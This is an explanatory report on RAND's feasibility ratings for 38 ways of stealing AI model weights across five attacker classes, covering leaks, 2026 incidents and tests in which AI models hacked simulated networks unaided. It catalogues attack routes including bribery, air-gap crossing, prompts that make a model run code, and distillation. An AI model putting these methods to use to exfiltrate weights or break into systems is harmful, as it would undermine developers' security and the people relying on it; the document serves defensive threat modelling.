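# Rating how feasible each way of stealing AI model weights is for each class of attacker

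## What is being rated, and why

Training an AI model on enormous amounts of text and other data adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model does its job well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the limits that the developer sets for its customers. Security analysts therefore try to judge which attackers could steal the weights, and how.

The best-known ratings of this kind are in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and five co-authors for RAND, an American non-profit research organisation. It lists 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights. It rates the feasibility of each one for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states, on a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (high), for a total of 190 ratings. The ratings cover only whether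 an attack would work, not how much damage a theft would do, although that damage is the reason for making them.

### Why a stolen copy is worth so much

Training a frontier model, one that matches or beats the most advanced models of its day, is expensive, but running it is cheap. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and an estimate that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A token is a piece of a word, and four tokens make about three words. At that price, one per cent of GPT-4's training cost would pay for about 156 billion tokens, or well over 100 billion words. RAND converts the price to "roughly $0.0065 per word", which is a thousand times too high and must mean per thousand words.

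A thief skips the data collection, the research and the training bill, and pays only to run the model. The thief still needs hardware and the model's architecture (the arrangement of the network that the weights fit into), though RAND thinks an attacker might infer the architecture from the weights. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a paper on how ready the US federal government is for AI-related threats, bases one of its scenarios on a foreign state that steals a powerful model from an American developer. It quotes the RAND team's more careful claim that theft could, in some cases, give access to the full model at "a tiny fraction of the cost of training it".

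*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) counts three losses when model weights are stolen, namely the developer's wasted investment, the country's lost lead and any abuse the thief intends. The researchers also asked more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and civil society what the field should do first. The most important item was a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets. Some of the paper's authors, as it discloses, work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI laboratories and gains when people take the threat seriously.

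More capable models are also more worth stealing. In April 2026 Anthropic presented Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding zero-days, which are software flaws that the vendor doesn't yet know about and so hasn't patched. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* concluded that the incentive to steal Anthropic's weights had risen sharply. There is no reason to steal weights that a developer has published for anyone to download, so guarding particular copies of them is pointless.

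RAND set aside a developer's other secrets because weights are easier to defend. An engineer can memorize a model's architecture, and many people need to know it. Training data often come from public sources. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, which makes copying them easier to notice, and most people who use them at work don't need to read the raw files. A company could therefore restrict access to those files, but it may not do so. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, says that so many teams help build a large model that many people end up with access to the weights. It also names the finished weights, after all training, as an attacker's most likely immediate target.

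### Steps in a theft

Breaking into a company is rarely enough to get the weights. Suppose a thief tricks an engineer into revealing a password. The password may open only the engineer's mail and a few shared folders. The thief still has to gain wider permissions, find the machines that hold the weights, read the files and move them out before anyone notices. Moving one terabyte over a steady 100-megabit-per-second connection takes about 22 hours.

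Security specialists call the whole sequence of an attacker's actions a kill chain. RAND rates only the steps that directly help an attacker reach the weights, gain access to them or take them, and it rates each step separately. A high score for a vector therefore means that an attacker can probably carry out that step, not that the same attacker can probably complete the theft. The steps don't have to involve computers. A burglary or a bribe can replace the use of a software flaw anywhere in the chain where it achieves the same result.

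### The nine categories

RAND sorts the 38 vectors into nine categories. The examples here paraphrase one vector from each.

| Category | Vectors | A plain example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Using a known flaw on a machine that nobody has updated |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining the access control system itself | 4 | Relying on a weakness that someone deliberately built into a login product |
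| Bypassing the primary security system altogether | 3 | Finding a second copy of the weights on a poorly guarded server |
| AI-specific attack vectors | 5 | Training an imitation on the model's answers |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Picking up information from a machine's radio emissions |
| Unauthorised physical access to systems | 7 | Planting a small device in an office |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Breaking into a supplier that holds the developer's information |
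| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee |

The attack vectors range from password guessing to armed break-in and military takeover. RAND says most security experts will recognise most of them, but even some senior experts do not know of certain tools or assume they are infeasible, especially those that well-funded states use. Other tools are cheaper than many specialists realise. For example, one commercially sold USB cable costs $180 and can give its owner full remote control of a device.

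The radio emissions in the table are a side channel, meaning information that a device leaks through its physical behaviour, such as its timing, power use or emitted signals. Training an imitation, known as distillation, gives the attacker a model that behaves like the target, but not the target's weights. It is on the list because RAND defined its subject as the "theft, copying, or mimicry" of weights. The list leaves out attacks that damage or misuse a model without helping anyone to take it, such as slipping corrupted examples into its training data.

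An insider is a person with legitimate access who steals the weights or helps others steal them. Insiders can do much more than accept bribes. For example, they can leave a spare copy of the weights somewhere unguarded or let a stranger through a door. RAND therefore treats the insider threat as part of many categories instead of giving it its own. The experts RAND consulted generally agreed that the risk is serious.

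### How a method got onto the list

RAND took its candidate attack vectors mainly from published literature and from suggestions by the experts it interviewed. It included a vector if it found evidence that someone had used it successfully against a real digital system. Without such evidence, a vector could still qualify if most of the experts who commented on it called it nascent but likely, as they did for several AI-specific methods. It could also qualify if several experts testified that real cases exist but that the evidence is not public. A small number of advanced methods that some states use were included on this basis. In the few cases where direct evidence was missing, the report cites analogous attacks instead.

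The rule does well at filtering out fanciful attacks, since the vast majority of the 38 vectors have a record of real use. However, that record concerns digital systems in general. The report's examples of organisations that spent heavily on security and still suffered severe breaches include American intelligence agencies, the Iranian nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft, and the attackers in those cases were not after a frontier model's weights. A method that worked on an intelligence agency is plainly worth worrying about, but how well it would work against an AI developer depends on where the weights are stored and who can reach them.

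The two routes that rely on experts are weaker. "Most of those who commented" may be a handful of people, and they were forecasting. Testimony about secret operations may be the best information available on what states can do, but readers can't check it. Still, requiring public evidence for every vector would have excluded the methods that states hide best, which would be an odd omission in this field.

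Any such rule also leaves out attack methods known only to the attackers who have them. RAND assumes that such methods exist, particularly among states, some of which have developed new kinds of attack years or decades before anyone else discovered them. The list is therefore best read as a minimum set of the methods available to attackers.

### What the ratings are for

Security teams at companies that build frontier models already have their own threat models, or accounts of who might attack and how. They can compare these with the ratings. For example, a team that thinks side channels are too exotic to matter can see what outside specialists thought, then adjust the ratings for what it knows about its own buildings and networks.

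RAND also defines five levels of protection, one for each class of attacker, and uses the ratings to help decide the level at which a given safeguard first becomes necessary. It considers other factors too, such as the need for several layers of defence in case one fails.

Governments are the remaining audience. By the time the report appeared, Anthropic and OpenAI had both published documents that tie a model's capabilities to the safety measures it requires. Outsiders find such promises hard to assess. Officials need a way to ask which attackers a company's security would stop, and the company needs a way to answer without revealing how its defences work. A common list of methods and attackers gives both sides shared terms for that discussion. RAND argues that when the public would share the consequences, it is risky to leave the matter to each company's own staff, whose views may be idiosyncratic.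 The report has at least found readers inside the industry, as the Google DeepMind paper refers readers to it for a detailed account of how to protect weights.

### A nearly empty public record

Ideally, these ratings would rest on counts of attempts and successes for each class of attacker and each method, but nobody has published such counts for weight theft, and there may be very few cases to count. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* with guidance from over 100 experts, knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

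The nearest precedents are leaks. According to RAND's report, which cites press coverage of Meta and Mistral, a model that ranked among the best of its day has leaked irrecoverably at least once, and arguably twice. Meta had been sharing its LLaMA model with approved researchers when a copy appeared online in early 2023. In January 2024, the head of Mistral, a French developer, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked one of its models. These cases are good evidence that leaked weights can't be recovered. But because both companies had already given copies to outsiders, the leaks are poor evidence of how hard it is to break in and steal weights.

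Press coverage from 2026 describes two security incidents involving Anthropic but no confirmed theft of model weights. Fortune (2026) reported that in March Anthropic accidentally exposed about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. The company blamed human error in packaging a release, and the exposed code did not include the model's weights. The following month, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described how unauthorised people had gained access to Mythos, reportedly by guessing its location. Despite the word "leaked" in the headline, using a model is different from having a copy of it, because the developer can cut off a user's access.

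Two more incidents became public in October. Researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, announced that their AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that did not extend to model weights. US prosecutors also charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in a conference room. The device was plugged into the back of a television, and OpenAI had "no indications" that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). If the charge is right, the episode involved an insider, a planted device and eavesdropping, which belong to different parts of RAND's list.

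Both assurances come from the company that suffered the incident, and the OpenAI statement dates from the first days of an investigation. A thin public record could also mean either a lot of theft or very little. RAND points out that most intrusions by advanced state-run groups go undiscovered for years, and that many of the national security experts it spoke to said the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Analysts who counted only the known cases would then rate the strongest attackers too low. That argument is fair, but it requires outsiders to rely on people who cannot show their evidence, and the public record would be just as thin if weight theft has been rare because few have seriously tried.

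Even if ten more thefts came to light and each had used four methods, they would supply examples for at most 40 of the 190 ratings, and an example does not establish a success rate. For now, someone has to estimate the ratings from thefts of other things, laboratory work and the experience of people who have attacked or defended comparable systems.

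## The five attacker classes

RAND divides attackers into five classes, which it calls operational capacity categories and numbers OC1 to OC5. It defines each class by describing an imaginary team's size, skill, time, money and starting position. A real operation belongs to the class whose imaginary team could achieve about as much.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Starting position | Examples |
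|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing prepared | Hobbyists, or skilled hackers who attack at random |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own hacking tools and servers | Individual professionals, or capable groups on a low-priority job |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million, but far less for an insider | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access | Famous criminal groups, rich terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
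| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top such institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | Access and infrastructure built up over decades, and state resources | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

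State resources include legal cover and the power to intercept communications. OC4 and OC5 attackers include hackers, people who recruit human sources, and people who carry out physical operations.

The classes describe operations, so the same people can appear in more than one. A skilled hacker who uses one attack against thousands of strangers counts as OC1. A state's intelligence service may run an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another. To know which class it faces, an AI developer has to consider both how much a state wants its weights and how skilled that state's hackers are.

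Each class's budget is a ceiling, and the ceilings rise unevenly, by factors of 10, 100, 10 and 100. Three hackers with $100,000 exceed the OC2 ceiling, so they fall in OC3, the same class as a team with ten times their money. The budgets also exclude whatever the attacker already owns. RAND warns against judging an attack by its full price. For example, someone might pay $500,000 to buy or develop a way of breaking into the Chrome browser, but a state that already has one can reuse it for much less.

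According to the definitions, the leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. With the maximum staff and budget for OC4, 100 operations would take 10,000 people and $1 billion. RAND gives no source for the number of operations, but it is plausible given two other figures RAND cites: a US military budget of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and a remark by the FBI's director which implied that China has more than 175,000 hackers. If the number is right, OC4 operations are routine for these states, and a company with something valuable to steal shouldn't treat one as an extraordinary event.

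### Nested classes, scored by their best member

By definition, each class has all the abilities of the classes below it. Real attackers differ in funding, skill, numbers, access and infrastructure, and RAND admits that a single scale simplifies these differences. It uses one because developers and officials want to strengthen protection in steps as models become more capable, which requires ranking attackers in steps too. Without nesting, a company that could stop an intelligence agency might still fail to stop a gang, and a higher security level would not guarantee everything that a lower one does. The published scores are consistent with this definition, since no class scores lower than a weaker one on any of the 38 vectors.

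Nesting makes more sense for an attacker's ability than for its willingness to go ahead given the costs and risks, and the scores take both into account. A criminal with little to lose might threaten an engineer when a foreign intelligence service would hesitate for fear of a diplomatic row. RAND gives OC3 and OC4 the same score for extortion, 4 out of 5, which means a 60 to 80 per cent chance of success.

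Attackers within a class vary too, and each score describes the member who is best at that attack. This suits a defender, who has to stop the best of them, but readers can learn little from the scores about a typical member. For example, OC2 gets a 4 for social engineering (tricking people into helping), but that doesn't mean 60 to 80 of every 100 professional hackers would succeed at it.

RAND is inconsistent about which attacker in a class the scores describe. A note under the scores says they give the chance for "a single arbitrary actor" in the class, which sounds like one picked at random, but the longer explanation says the most capable actor. The longer explanation is probably the one to follow, because the researchers gave it to their experts. Still, any expert who had a typical attacker in mind would have lowered the scores.

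### Gangs and employees in one class

OC3 includes both ten professional criminals and a single insider, such as a senior researcher with a grudge. The criminals have far more money, tools and skill, but they start without the access to sensitive systems that the insider may already have.

RAND groups the two together in OC3 because robust protection against either takes a similar level of investment, even though the specific measures only partly overlap. Its third security level includes all the measures needed against both. OC3 is, in effect, the only one of the five classes defined by the defender's costs rather than by what the attacker has. That works well enough for a company deciding how much protection to buy, but it describes the threat poorly.

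Applying the best-member rule to such a mixed class makes the problem worse, because the best member can change from one vector to the next. OC3 scores 4 for finding and using a zero-day, where the best member is presumably a criminal team. It scores 3 for direct physical access to sensitive systems, where the best member is presumably an employee with a badge and OC2 scores only 1. RAND doesn't say which member each score describes. Together, the OC3 scores describe an attacker with both a criminal team's hacking skill and an employee's physical access. Some gangs recruit an employee, but most real OC3 attackers will be weaker than the scores indicate on at least some vectors.

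Nesting the classes also implies that OC4 has an insider's access, since it would have every ability found in OC3. In practice, though, a foreign service must recruit or plant an insider, and OC4 scores only 3 for getting its own candidate hired. Scoring outsiders and insiders separately would have resolved most of these problems, but it would have added 38 ratings to the 190.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) still puts gangs and insiders in one class. It extends the method from weights to the techniques and know-how behind AI models, but reprints all five definitions unchanged and gives the same reason for combining the two groups.

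### Where Lapsus$ fits

Lapsus$, a hacking and extortion group, is hard to place on the scale. Its members included teenagers, yet in early 2022 it breached Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia. It took source code from Microsoft, which is why RAND lists the company among well-defended victims. The group mostly got in by tricking employees or paying them for their logins, and was not particularly known for finding new software flaws.

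Lapsus$ looks more like OC2 than like OC3's ten seasoned professionals if it is classified by its members' experience, but its results look like those of the famous criminal groups in OC3. Classifying it by results is circular, because the analyst uses its breach of Microsoft to place it in OC3 and then to conclude that OC3 attackers can breach companies like Microsoft. An analyst who reasons this way will never find a case in which a weak class did better than its scores.

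Classifying attackers by resources at least allows the scores to be checked. The score of 4 for social engineering suggests that a lone professional can probably trick someone at an average technology company and get closer to the weights. Microsoft is better defended than average, but a group that tries many companies needs only a few of them to make a mistake. The bribery scores fit less well. OC2 scores 1, meaning at most a 20 per cent chance of success, and OC3 scores 4, although offering an employee money for a password depends more on boldness than on money.

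Brass-Gershovich and colleagues offer a likely explanation. Their experts judged several attacks feasible even for OC1, including social engineering and the use of exposed passwords, because these attacks succeed mainly through the defender's mistakes. Their study concerned stolen know-how, but weight thieves can exploit careless employees too. For such attacks, the attacker's team size and budget are rather weak predictors of success.

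None of this shows how often such groups succeed. Lapsus$ became famous because it broke into well-known companies, and nobody keeps a list of the teenagers who tried and failed.

### Other ways to sort attackers

The Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat*, written for the Pentagon in 2013, has six tiers, based mainly on what attackers can do with software flaws:

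- Tiers I and II mostly exploit known flaws. Tier I relies on other people's tools, while Tier II can write its own.
- Tiers III and IV can discover new flaws. Tier IV does so in larger, well-organised teams, either criminal or state-run.
- Tiers V and VI can create flaws, for instance by tampering with a product before it reaches the customer. Tier VI adds spies, bribery, blackmail and physical access, and can run many such operations at the same time.

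An advantage of the older scheme is that investigators may be able to tell from an attack's traces whether it used a new flaw, whereas they can rarely tell the attacker's budget. However, the traces can make an attacker look weaker than it is. The Defense Science Board says that strong attackers use the simplest method that will work, partly to hide among the many ordinary attacks and partly to keep their best tools secret. It also warns that states sometimes work through proxies, which gives middling groups access to top-tier abilities. RAND's definitions handle proxies better because they classify the operation and can count any help the state provides.

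The two schemes differ on what makes an attacker strong. The tier scheme mentions bribery and blackmail only in its description of Tier VI, whereas RAND gives OC3 a 4 for each. The example of Lapsus$ supports RAND's ratings here. Tampering with products on their way to the customer requires a Tier V state in the tier scheme, but RAND also gives OC3 a 4 for attacks through the services, equipment and code that a company relies on. The eleven years between the two reports may explain some of that gap. The top classes also differ, since Tier VI is distinguished by how many difficult operations a state can run at once and OC5 by how much a state commits to a single target.

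The IEC 62443 standards, which cover industrial control systems, define four levels of protection in words instead of figures. Level 1 protects against casual or accidental violations. Level 2 protects against deliberate attackers with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation. Levels 3 and 4 protect against sophisticated attackers who know industrial systems, with moderate resources and motivation at level 3 and extended resources and high motivation at level 4. Terms like "moderate" are more open to interpretation than RAND's figures. But the standards explicitly include motivation, which Lapsus$ seems to have had plenty of. Words like "moderate resources" also stay accurate longer than dollar figures when the price of skill falls.

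### When a model supplies the skill

The figures in RAND's definitions are a useful guide to an attacker's strength only while skill is expensive. An amateur with $1,000 and a free weekend couldn't hire an expert in breaking into company networks, so a small budget implied a weak attacker. The price of skill is now falling quickly. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) argued that AI's main risk in cyberattacks is that it could drastically reduce the time, money or skill needed for the stages that used to demand the most. The paper tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved only 11 of 50 hacking challenges, and concluded that AI was mostly making attackers faster.

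Results from late 2026 are far stronger. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on the hardest simulated network that the institute, a British government body, had built. Both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The testers hadn't planted a way in, so the models had to find their own. As recently as April, the institute had reported the first success by any model on an easier test, a simulation of a small, weakly defended company.

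GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026). The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, a twentieth of an OC1 attacker's budget. However, the conditions favoured the model, because the testers had switched off its safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave it a head start. Even so, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says that organisations must reassess their resilience, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

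Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers tests on real software and hardware rather than a simulated network, again with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several zero-days, some of them in widely used software and in mobile systems. But it failed most of the challenges that Irregular rated medium or hard, and all of those rated elite, the highest difficulty. Irregular sells this kind of testing, but commercial interest is unlikely to explain why it reported those failures.

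In 2024, RAND scored finding and exploiting a zero-day at 1 for OC1, 2 for OC2 and 4 for OC3. The OC1 score now looks too low for an amateur who can get an unrestricted model of this strength. RAND marked seven vectors as likely to change very rapidly, including social engineering and all five of the AI-specific ones, but finding zero-days was not among them.

Getting an unrestricted model is an obstacle, because OpenAI's public versions have safeguards. Models with downloadable weights are easier to misuse, but they were about seven months behind the leading closed models in tests by the AI Security Institute, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. One long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, but only $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a downloadable Chinese model. An OC1 attacker could pay for about 840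 DeepSeek runs, although they wouldn't necessarily succeed, and the tests had no active defenders.

Further progress could remove most of the human labour. One way a model can reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this threshold.

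RAND's definitions can still apply when attackers use AI, because they compare an operation with what a human team could do. An amateur whose model performs like ten experts belongs in OC3, however little the model cost. But defenders can no longer assume that an attacker with a small budget is weak. A company that settled for the second security level because no crime syndicate would bother with it now has to consider the people, possibly many, who have a syndicate's hacking skills but don't belong to one.

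Rodriguez and colleagues proposed measuring how AI changes the cost of a "basket" of typical attacks, much as statisticians track consumer prices with a basket of goods. Analysts could use such an index to update the budget ceilings each year. Until they do, a figure such as $10,000 reflects what an attack team could afford in 2024.

### What AI doesn't supply

A model can write a persuasive message to an engineer, but it doesn't give its user a network of human agents, a way into a locked building, decades of access to other people's networks or a government that will protect them from arrest. Those resources account for much of the difference between OC3 and the two classes above it. For evading physical access controls, RAND gives OC3 a 1, OC4 a 3 and OC5 a 5. It gives the same three scores for getting a candidate hired. The 2026 hacking tests don't justify changing these scores.

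AI may therefore produce attackers who are excellent with software but very weak at everything else. Such attackers don't fit well on a nested scale, because analysts who put them in OC4 for their hacking would also credit them with spies and burglars they don't have, while leaving them in OC1 would ignore the hacking. Developers will probably have to rate these attackers one vector at a time, raising the scores for software attacks and leaving the scores for physical and human attacks unchanged.

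The Defense Science Board describes a Cold War case that illustrates the difference. Between 1976 and 1984, Soviet electronics hidden in 16 IBM typewriters at the US embassy in Moscow and the US mission in Leningrad transmitted nearly every keystroke to a nearby listening post. The devices used circuit technology that engineers at the US National Security Agency had never seen. The Soviets could install them because they had unfettered access to the typewriters at customs checkpoints. A future model might help an amateur design something as clever, but no model can give an amateur that kind of access.

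## What the published scores mean and what they say

Each of the 190 scores that Nevo and colleagues published for RAND stands for a range of probabilities that the attack succeeds. A 1 means up to 20 per cent, a 2 means 20 to 40 per cent, a 3 means 40 to 60 per cent, a 4 means 60 to 80 per cent and a 5 means more than 80 per cent. RAND reached each score by roughly averaging and rounding specialists' opinions, and the scores describe what was feasible in 2024.

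The bands are equally wide, which makes the scale easy to use but groups very different success rates together at both ends. An attack that works once in a thousand tries and one that works once in six both score 1, though a company would want to treat them very differently. An attack that fails one time in ten scores 5, the same as one that never fails. Each one-point rise also improves the attacker's chances by a different proportion. Going by the middle of each band, a rise from 1 to 2 triples the chance of success, from 10 to 30 per cent, while a rise from 4 to 5 increases it by less than a third, from 70 to 90 per cent.

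RAND describes attacks that score 1 as "likely infeasible", which is a strong phrase for something that might work one time in six. It is safer to read a 1 as "unlikely to work on any one attempt".

### An average company with frontier weights

How likely an attack is to work depends on the victim. RAND's scores assume an average technology company with only the security that is available everywhere, which corresponds to the first and lowest of RAND's five security levels. RAND described this victim in the longer explanation it gave its experts, but in the note under the scores it mentions only "a single arbitrary target".

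A company at the first security level encrypts its weights as best it can and keeps most copies in a cloud provider's guarded data centre. Staff log in with a password, often of at least eight characters, plus a code from a text message or an app. The company installs software updates within two weeks, or a month if an update is difficult. Its security team may be one person, who looks for flaws at least once a year. Companies at the second level also hire outsiders to test their defences, issue hardware security keys for logging in and forbid staff to keep weights on laptops. Those at the third level add a programme for catching insiders.

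This victim is somewhat hypothetical, because average technology companies don't own frontier models. A real frontier developer is probably better protected. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that most frontier developers may already have the measures that the lower levels require. If so, some of the scores are too high for such a developer, especially those for attacks that basic precautions stop. Scores for attacks on AI software could instead be too low. RAND thinks that the fast pace of AI development has left core AI tools less secure than most software engineers are used to, and a frontier developer depends on those tools far more than an average company does.

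RAND makes one exception to the basic-security rule: if an attack exists to beat a particular defence, it assumes that the company has that defence. Its example is specialised hardware that protects secrets even from someone holding the device. The same exception presumably covers air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside world. OC5 scores 4 for getting into one, so an air gap would probably fail against a top-priority state operation. Air gaps can fail because people still carry data in and out. RAND cites a count of 17 families of malicious software that crossed air gaps on USB devices over 15 years, all of them suspected state tools. One of its experts said that classified air-gapped networks have about 300 unintended communications a year.

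The exception makes it risky to compare one row of scores with another. OC3 scores only 2 for air-gapped networks, but that low score doesn't apply to a company without an air gap, because a gang would have none to cross.

The scores for states also rest on the assumption that the state is foreign and wants to steal the weights secretly. RAND warns that developers will find it much harder to protect their weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power domestically. For these developers, the scores in the OC4 and OC5 columns are probably too low.

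### What counts as success

Each score applies to a single operation, so an attacker who makes many attempts has a higher chance of succeeding at least once. An operation succeeds if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if it doesn't obtain them. In RAND's example, an attacker exploits a flaw to run code on a random company device. The attack fails if the device has no useful permissions, but succeeds if the device offers a way to get closer to the weights, even with several harder steps remaining.

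Without this definition, some of the scores would contradict RAND's own security levels. The victim has first-level security, which should "likely thwart" amateurs, yet amateurs score 3 for three of the methods. Both claims can be true if amateurs often get in but rarely get much further.

The definition also leaves experts to decide how much progress is enough. An engineer's password clearly counts if the engineer works with the weights. A receptionist's password might also count, since the thief could use it to send the engineer convincing messages, but that case is less clear. So two experts could agree on every fact about an attack and still score it differently.

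### Three conditions in one number

For an attack to succeed under RAND's definition, the weakness has to exist at the company, the attacker has to be able to exploit it, and the attacker has to be willing to go ahead despite the costs and risks. The experts gave one overall estimate, but the definition implies a multiplication:

chance of success = chance that the weakness exists × chance that the attacker can exploit it if it exists × chance that the attacker is willing to if able

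A score can easily be low even when each of the three chances is fairly high. If each is 70 per cent, multiplying them gives about 34 per cent, which is a 2. A 5 requires all three to be above 80 per cent, and above about 93 per cent if they are equal.

A low score doesn't show which condition is missing, and the right response depends on that. Military takeover has the lowest scores, with a 1 for every class except OC5, which gets a 2. RAND doesn't think the operation itself would be hard for a state, whose soldiers train to attack much tougher targets. The enormous cost and likely retaliation hold the state back, so the score could rise in a crisis without any change in technology or in the company's defences. Breaking into protected hardware also scores low, but the obstacle is skill. Only large organisations that carry out physical attacks at scale are likely to have the expertise, and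 other attackers wouldn't gain it because of a political crisis.

Some of the higher scores also imply that attackers are very willing to act, because an attack can't be more likely to succeed than it is to be attempted. OC5's 4 for armed break-in means at least a 60 per cent chance that a leading state would send armed people into a technology company, and its 2 for military takeover means at least a 20 per cent chance that it would send troops. These figures would be astonishing as forecasts, but they are easier to accept under RAND's condition that the attacker is willing to use the method "when necessary to steal model weights". A state with a quieter option would presumably take it. The figures still seem high, and some experts may have been thinking mainly about whether a state could carry out such attacks.

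An attacker's ability to exploit a weakness includes the ability to carry out any earlier attacks this requires. For example, expanding illegitimate access means using a foothold in a network to gain wider permissions, so the attacker must get the foothold first. OC3 scores 5 for this, which makes sense only if OC3 attackers can nearly always get a foothold somewhere. OC3 also scores 5 for social engineering, so the two scores are consistent.

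### The 38 rows

The table below gives all of RAND's scores, with the methods in plainer words. It groups the methods by the weakest class of attacker that scores above 1, RAND's threshold for calling an attack feasible. An asterisk marks a method that RAND thinks could change very rapidly.

| Weakest class above 1 | Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 (10 vectors) | Social engineering * | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
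| | Known flaws on machines that nobody has updated | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| | Exposed passwords and keys | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| | Expanding illegitimate access | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| | Extra, less secure copies of the weights or other sensitive data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| | Prompts that make a model run code * | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| | Planting portable devices | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| | Known flaws without a complete fix | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
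| | Guessing and cracking passwords * | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| | Misconfiguration | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| OC2 (5 vectors) | Finding and using individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| | Tampering with the AI supply chain * | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| | Attacks through services and equipment | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| | Attacks through outside code | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| | Existing flaws in AI software and hardware * | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
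| OC3 (14 vectors) | Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| | Extortion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| | Physical access to devices outside the premises | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| | A large stock of zero-days | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| | Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| | Direct physical access to sensitive systems | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| | Access that the company's leaders approve | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
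| | Code flaws in the access control system | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| | Weaker alternative ways to log in | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| | Suppliers that hold the company's information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| | Getting into air-gapped networks | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| | Breaking encryption or authentication | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| | Stealing a secret that a whole protocol relies on | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| | Distillation: training an imitation * | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
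| OC4 (8 vectors) | Evading physical access controls | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| | Candidate placement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| | Financial or legal leverage over the company | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| | Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| | Extraction: working out weights from a model's answers * | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| | Side channels | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| | Breaking into protected hardware | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
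| | Deliberate backdoors in the access control system | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| OC5 (1 vector) | Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The ten methods open to amateurs mostly exploit carelessness, such as late updates, exposed passwords and forgotten copies. The five that begin with OC2 mostly involve software that other people wrote, and four of them have identical scores. The OC3 group is the largest and most varied. The methods that begin with OC4 tend to need spies, specialised laboratories or influence over other organisations.

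Counting how often each class receives each score shows where the big differences lie.

| Class | Scores of 1 | Scores of 2 | Scores of 3 | Scores of 4 | Scores of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 28 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| OC2 | 23 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| OC3 | 9 | 10 | 6 | 11 | 2 |
| OC4 | 1 | 8 | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| OC5 | 0 | 2 | 7 | 9 | 20 |

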